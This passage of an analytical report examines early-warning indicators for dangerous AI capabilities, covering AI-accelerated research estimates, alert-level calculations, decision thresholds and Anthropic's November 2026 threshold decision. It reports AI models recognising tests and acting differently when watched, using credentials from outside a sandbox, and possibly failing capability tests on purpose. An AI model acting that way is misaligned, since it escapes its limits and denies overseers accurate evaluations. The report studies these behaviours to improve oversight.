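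Two of the unreleased models, Model 2 and an early version of Model 3, lead public ones by only 1.6 to 1.7 points on Anthropic's index, or about three weeks of progress at the current rate of 29 points a year. dprkay points out that they have the same dates as released models, and infers that they are different checkpoints from the same training runs. If the inference is right, these models add less independent evidence than their number suggests, because chance variation in a training run is likely to affect both of its checkpoints.

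Anthropic's published speedup estimates rose quickly that autumn. In late September, according to thezvi, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 gave a speedup of at least 1.5, which was too low to establish a doubling. Within about six weeks the estimate rose to 1.7 and then 1.9. Part of the increase reflects newer models and part may reflect noise, so it isn't evidence of a further acceleration in those six weeks. But a reader who saw only the September estimate would have concluded that the doubling was still some way off.

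METR's companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), suggests that the official warnings were late. METR agrees with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. KSL quotes METR's view that the public risk report of August "overall understates the level of acceleration". If the July models had crossed the threshold, the public learned of it just over 16 weeks later. In that case, the investigation was a lagging indicator of the first crossing, although it may still give early notice of fuller automation.

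### What experts had expected

Expert forecasts are a natural comparison, since a company or government without good indicators would probably ask experts instead. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a pilot study from METR, started from the possibility that AI agents would match researchers on months-long projects in under a decade, and that automated research might then compress years of progress into months. Experts were therefore considering the right question early, but their numerical forecasts were too low.

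thezvi recalls that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. The top of that range equals the lowest figure that METR now finds unsurprising. Greenblatt may have meant only the part of the speedup that AI causes, but METR's central estimates put that part at about 1.7. Cotra's forecasts from January for software engineering had also turned out too cautious within weeks.

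*AI 2027*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in 2025, made bolder predictions, with AI speeding up AI research until progress becomes extremely fast. thezvi judges METR's finding to be several months ahead of the scenario's timeline. Naam uses a different measure, the length of tasks that agents complete in real research at OpenAI and Google, and finds the scenario's forecast too high by a factor of more than 100. If both comparisons hold, the scenario underestimated the speed of research and greatly overestimated the reliability of agents. One explanation is that a fast but unreliable assistant can speed up a research team considerably as long as people check its work, an effect that is easy to underrate in a scenario about autonomous agents.

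Informal expert judgement did no better than the indicators in these two cases. AISI's trends projected slower growth in cyber capability than occurred, and the experts were too cautious about AI research. Because the trends had a stated method, AISI could see within months that they had failed and by roughly how much. An informal prediction of a 1.3 speedup is harder to score unless it specifies the measure, the baseline and the date.

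Both cases are also biased samples, because they stand out for how much capability changed. Anyone who studies only large surprises will find that forecasts were too low. A fair count of false alarms would include abilities that experts predicted or trends suggested for 2026 but that did not arrive, such as agents that reliably finish long research tasks alone. Benjamin Todd has extrapolated from Anthropic's record of automated research to make a forecast that such a count could include. In a post that thezvi quotes, he expects Claude to lead internal research by mid-2027 and thinks it plausible that research will be almost fully automated by the end of that year.

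## From an indicator to a decision

An early warning helps only if the developer has already decided how to respond. Several developers have set out their planned responses in safety frameworks built around their capability thresholds. Safeguards take time to prepare, so a developer also needs an alert level, set below the threshold, at which preparation or closer testing begins.

### Alert levels in developers' frameworks

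The Frontier Model Forum describes how developers were beginning to do this in April 2025. Some track indicators that take little compute to measure, such as log-perplexity on scientific text, throughout training and compare them with the pattern of earlier models. A model that improves by a small, predictable amount goes through the standard tests. If an indicator jumps in an area linked to a serious risk, the developer may investigate at once. If closer tests confirm the capability, the developer may then tighten security for the rest of the training run, restrict access to the model and add safeguards before its own staff start using it.

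Whether a developer needs to act during training depends on the danger. Amateurs usually can't misuse a model until it is released, so the developer can address that danger shortly before release. But a capable adversary could steal a model during training, and a model that can act on its own could do something unexpected inside the company.

Many developers also decide in advance on a performance gain or a period of time after which they will run the full tests, even if the model seems far from any threshold. This protects them against a jump in capability that the early-warning indicators missed. An unexpectedly low score can also justify more testing, because the test may be faulty or the model may be failing it on purpose.

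Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, introduced in 2024, ties its alerts to the testing schedule. The company initially aimed to test models at every sixfold increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. The alerts were meant to leave a buffer until the next round of tests. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels for each kind of risk it tracks. A model at the High level needs safeguards before release, and a model at the Critical level also needs them during development. A model reaching High is therefore also a signal for OpenAI to prepare for Critical.

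An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to keep its standard safeguards if a model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. Careful people could easily disagree about whether a model met that condition.

### Watching for the component abilities

One way to judge more precisely how far a model is from a dangerous ability is to list the abilities it would need first. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, calls these "but for" skills in *Precursory Capabilities* (2025), because the dangerous ability would be impossible without them. It wants developers to arrange the skills in zones, from basic abilities to those closest to an unacceptable risk. Developers would tell government bodies such as AISI as soon as they found one of the skills in a model, before releasing the model. Each zone could also have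 its own safeguards.

The absence of a necessary skill is more informative than its presence. Suppose an intrusion requires a model to find a flaw, write an attack that exploits it and then move through the network. A model that can't write the attack can't complete the intrusion alone, however good it is at the other two steps. But a model with all three skills may still fail to combine them, so an alert based on the skills will sometimes be a false alarm, as in Howe's trap-language runs.

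Even the absence of a skill is reassuring only if the list of necessary skills is correct. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a model without a supposedly necessary skill may still help an attacker in some way that nobody tested. An attacker could also combine two models, using one to find flaws and the other to write attacks.

Apollo Research wants standards bodies to agree on common lists, with the Frontier Model Forum starting the process. Without common lists, a government institute that received warnings from two companies could not easily tell whether the companies had found the same thing.

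### Calculating an alert level

When a capability has a time horizon, a developer can calculate how far below the threshold to set the alert. Suppose the threshold is an 8-hour horizon, horizons double every 4 months, the safeguards take 3 months to prepare, and the developer tests its best model every 2 months.

In the worst case, the model scores just below the alert level in one test. The developer discovers two months later that it has passed the level, and then needs three months to prepare. The alert must therefore be five months of growth below the threshold:

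alert level = threshold × 2^(−(preparation time + time between tests) / doubling time)

- Five months is 5/4, or 1.25, doublings.
- In that time, the horizon grows by a factor of 2^1.25, or about 2.38.
- The alert level is 8/2.38, or about 3.4 hours.

If horizons double every 8 months instead, five months is only 0.625 doublings and the alert level is about 5.2 hours. Testing more often also allows a higher alert level:

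| Time between tests | Alert level, 4-month doubling | Alert level, 8-month doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 4.0 hours | 5.7 hours |
| 2 months | 3.4 hours | 5.2 hours |
| 6 months | 1.7 hours | 3.7 hours |

Overestimating the doubling time does more damage than underestimating it. If the developer plans for a doubling time of 8 months and the true figure is 4, the horizon goes from 5.2 to 8 hours in two and a half months. Up to two of those months may pass before the next test, which leaves as little as two weeks to prepare. A developer that plans for 4 months when the true figure is 8 has at least eight months to do three months' work. AISI lowered its estimate for cyber tasks from 8 months to 4.7 within three months, so a mistake of this size is quite possible.

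METR's published horizons allow a rough check. In August 2025, GPT-5 would have triggered an alert at 3.4 hours, six months before Claude Opus 4.6 became the first model in the earlier table to exceed 8 hours. An alert at 5.2 hours would have come only with Claude Opus 4.5 in November, less than three months before Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 barely exceeded these alert levels, so METR's later correction could have delayed either alert.

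The check also shows a weakness in the formula, which assumes smooth growth. Claude Opus 4.6 had more than twice the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5. A slightly larger jump could take a developer's models from below a 3.4-hour alert to above the 8-hour threshold in a single release. Testing checkpoints during training would reduce this risk.

### How probable is probable enough

An alarm usually leaves the developer unsure whether the event will happen. It can then compare the expected cost of acting with the expected cost of waiting. If p is the probability of the event, acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) times the cost of a false alarm, and waiting has an expected cost of p times the cost of a miss. Acting is cheaper when

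p > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should act when the probability exceeds 1/21, or about 5%. The threshold depends only on this ratio, so the two harms can be measured in any common unit.

The rule explains why a framework needs more than one level. Extra tests are cheap and a long delay is expensive, so they call for different amounts of evidence. The costs here are invented, and the table assumes that each response would prevent the same harm:

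| Response | Cost if unnecessary | Cost of a miss | Act if the probability exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run extra tests | 0.1 | 20 | 0.5% |
| Prepare safeguards | 1 | 20 | 5% |
| Delay a release by months | 10 | 20 | 33% |

If safeguards would prevent only half the harm, a miss counts half as much. Preparing them would then make sense above a probability of about 9%, instead of 5%.

Under this rule, a noisy indicator can be useful even if only the absence of an alarm would change a decision. In the earlier example of the acceleration detector, the probability of a real acceleration was 10% before the test, about 21% after an alarm and about 2% without one. The limit for preparing safeguards is 5%, so the developer should already be preparing them before the test and could stop only if no alarm came. Neither result would justify a long delay.

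The hardest part is agreeing on the size of the losses, partly because they fall on different people. A developer bears most of the loss from an unnecessary delay, while much of the harm from a missed danger would fall on the public. A developer that counted only a quarter of that harm would set the two losses at 1 and 5, and would wait until the probability reached 17%. The Frontier Model Forum recommends separating the people who test a model from those who decide what to do with it. This protects testers from pressure to meet a deadline, but it doesn't change whose losses the decision-makers consider.

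### Why alert levels need margins

The 3.4-hour alert is low enough only if tests reveal everything a model can do, and they often miss a great deal. In AISI's cyber tests, a larger token budget lengthened one model's horizon about sixfold, or 2.6 doublings. If horizons double every four months, that is more than ten months of progress. GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 also depended heavily on the harness.

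A developer can allow for such gains by dividing the alert level by the gain it expects. If better elicitation might double the horizon after the test, the alert level should be 1.7 hours. Allowing for a sixfold gain would lower it to 34 minutes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have triggered that alert in February 2025, a year before the first 8-hour horizon, so the developer might have prepared far too early or stopped taking the alert seriously.

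It is usually better to find the gain by testing harder. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers keep versions of their models that rarely refuse requests, and sometimes train them further in the dangerous skill, because determined attackers can get around refusals. Testers can estimate the gain from previous experiments when a model is a small step up from an earlier one, but a large step requires new experiments. The developer then needs a margin only for techniques that nobody has tried yet, and can give each test result an expiry date.

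Tests can also mislead because the model recognises them. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes these two models as the same underlying model with different safeguards. Both said more often than any other recent Claude model that they suspected they were in a test. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic thinks this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

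The same article gives results from more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weak sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep a model from reaching anything outside. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. The improvement may be real, but the measured rate could also be low because the model recognised the tests. If a model recognised 90% of such tests and always behaved well when it did, a measured rate of 3.1% would mean a rate of 31% when it didn't suspect a test. Nobody has shown that this happened with Mythos 5.2.

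That experiment measured what the model chose to do. The equivalent problem in a test of capability would be a model that deliberately fails. Lowering the alert level would help little, because a model that can hide an ability may hide nearly all of it. Testers need other kinds of evidence, such as transcripts of ordinary work, where the model has less reason to suspect a test. Apollo Research argues that outside evaluators also need access to models' internals.

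### Anthropic's decision of November 2026

In November 2026, Anthropic had to decide whether it had crossed its own threshold for AI-accelerated research. The threshold applies if a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic considers some way off. It also applies if the pace of progress has doubled, or is expected to, and automation is a plausible cause.

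Anthropic (2026) clarified the second condition in April, after readers found the wording unclear. Doubling progress is not the same as doubling researchers' productivity, and the condition also requires that progress seem likely to speed up further if the trend continues.

The decision became public in an unusual place, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that Anthropic had filed as it prepared to sell shares. In this document, a company describes its business and risks to investors. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article with a bot as its second author, compares the successive versions.

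| Date | Document | Anthropic's statement |
|---|---|---|
| 26 October | Original filing | It might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| 2 November | First amendment | It had failed to notice one in time before, and "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 9 November | Claude Mythos 5.2 system card | It did not think this model had met the threshold, but was uncertain |
| 10 November | Second amendment | It had met the threshold, judging by expected future models and its overall pace |

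The last two statements are compatible, although they look contradictory, because Anthropic assessed one model in the system card and the direction of its research in the filing. thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes the key passage of the filing at length, and the passage confirms that Anthropic relied on the words "observe or expect" in its policy.

A good reason to let expectations count is that a rise in benchmark scores reflects research the company finished months earlier. If Anthropic had to wait until the scores proved that progress had doubled, the research that the safeguards should cover would already be over.

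Estimates of the current pace were close to the threshold of twice the old pace. According to thezvi, the system card estimates it at 1.88 times the old pace, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.62 to 2.28. When Anthropic repeated the fit 100 times, 32 of the results were 2 or higher. METR's separate estimate was 1.9. thezvi concludes that Anthropic could not confidently rule out a doubling and should have treated Mythos 5.2 as past the threshold.

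He is right about the uncertainty, but uncertainty is not evidence that the model had crossed the line. If the 32 results out of 100 mean roughly a 32% probability, the decision rule favors acting for anyone who thinks a miss is more than about twice as bad as a false alarm. If a miss is 20 times as bad, the case for acting is very strong. The 32% is only an approximation, because repeated fits don't capture every source of error, and it doesn't cover whether AI caused the acceleration.

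With an alert level of 1.5, preparations could have begun before anyone settled whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold of 2. In August, Anthropic reported that its leading indicators pointed to an acceleration of less than 2. METR calculated 1.97 from figures in the unredacted version, according to Zinner, although most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards the view that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by mid-July. The choice of 1.5 benefits from hindsight, but values from 1.3 to 3 would not have surprised METR, so an alarm set exactly at the threshold is likely to come late.

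### What followed the decision

Anthropic told investors that it was "evaluating the implications" and would publish further reports. According to Zinner, Anthropic's policy for this situation is to record all critical AI development activity and use AI to search the records for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people and AI systems. Anthropic also plans ambitious security research and systematic checks of its models' aims. Its internal testers should become better at finding ways around its safeguards than all the participants in its public bug-bounty programmes combined.

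These plans are substantial, but the filing gave outsiders little basis for judging the decision. Anthropic did not name the future models it had in mind or say how much acceleration it expected from them and when. The material it had redacted from METR's report included its forecasts for future models. Two days after the filing, Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

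Anthropic continued with its other plans after the decision. In the same amendment, it set a price range of $70 to $78 for its shares, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). The sale raised $81.3 billion, according to *„Claude“ kūrėja žengia į biržą* from the Lithuanian outlet tv3.lt. Anthropic had already lengthened its testing and added new kinds of evaluation for its newest models. "Pacing is not like pausing," its head of research product management, Dianne Penn, said in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic launches new AI models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*.

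The policy did not require a pause either. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy required safeguards at each capability level and included a commitment to pause. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated its own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone.

### Automatic limits or human judgement

Pachocki, who published OpenAI's log-perplexity levels, proposes that leading developers agree on limits, based on log-perplexity and other measurements, and commit not to cross them until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. The Free Press Journal reports that each limit would come with a concrete milestone, such as a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. Developers could move on to the next limit after reaching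 the milestone.

The best argument for such limits is that people tend to judge risk more leniently as models improve. thezvi complains that Anthropic's risk assessments are "a function of vibes" because staff collect a lot of data and then decide how they feel about it. He asks what result on the biological and cyber tests would have changed their minds. Unless it fixes a limit in advance, a company can approve a series of models, each only slightly more capable than the last, without ever deciding that the total increase is acceptable.

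A shared limit would also reduce the loss from an unnecessary delay. In the earlier example, that loss was 10, and delaying made sense only above a probability of 33%. If three quarters of the loss comes from falling behind competitors, it falls to 2.5 when everyone has to delay, and delaying makes sense above 11%.

The first argument against an automatic limit is that the measurements are imperfect. Log-perplexity hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so a limit just below GPT-4's level would have allowed nearly all of the progress in those years. Developers could also respond to a limit by shifting spending from pretraining to reinforcement learning, which would make log-perplexity a worse guide than it is now. Pachocki acknowledges several weaknesses of the measure, including that companies use different data. This is presumably why he also wants other measurements, but a rule that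 combines several measures has to specify what happens when they disagree.

Fixed rules can also be wrong in ways that only become clear during a test. The Frontier Model Forum notes that testers often discover flaws in an experiment while running it, so committing to every detail beforehand is sometimes a mistake. On this view, an indicator should determine which questions people have to answer, but people should decide the answers. However, those people may have a great deal to gain from one answer, as Anthropic's leaders did when they assessed their threshold during a share sale.

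Developers could use both approaches, depending on how much the response costs. Extra tests and an outside review cost little, so an alert could start them automatically, and no one would be allowed to skip them. A long pause is expensive enough that people should be able to override the indicator, provided they publish their reasons and someone outside the company can examine the evidence. Pachocki's proposal goes further and would forbid developers to cross the limit until they reached the milestone. Such a ban is easier to defend if the limit is based on a measurement closely connected to a specific danger, which log-perplexity so far is not.

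Any shared limit would also depend on checking that everyone keeps to it. Two companies can share a metric, as Microsoft and OpenAI do with log-perplexity. But a developer could cross a limit with an internal model months before releasing anything, and competitors could not measure that model themselves. An outside inspector would need access to models in training, which is more than METR had at Anthropic.
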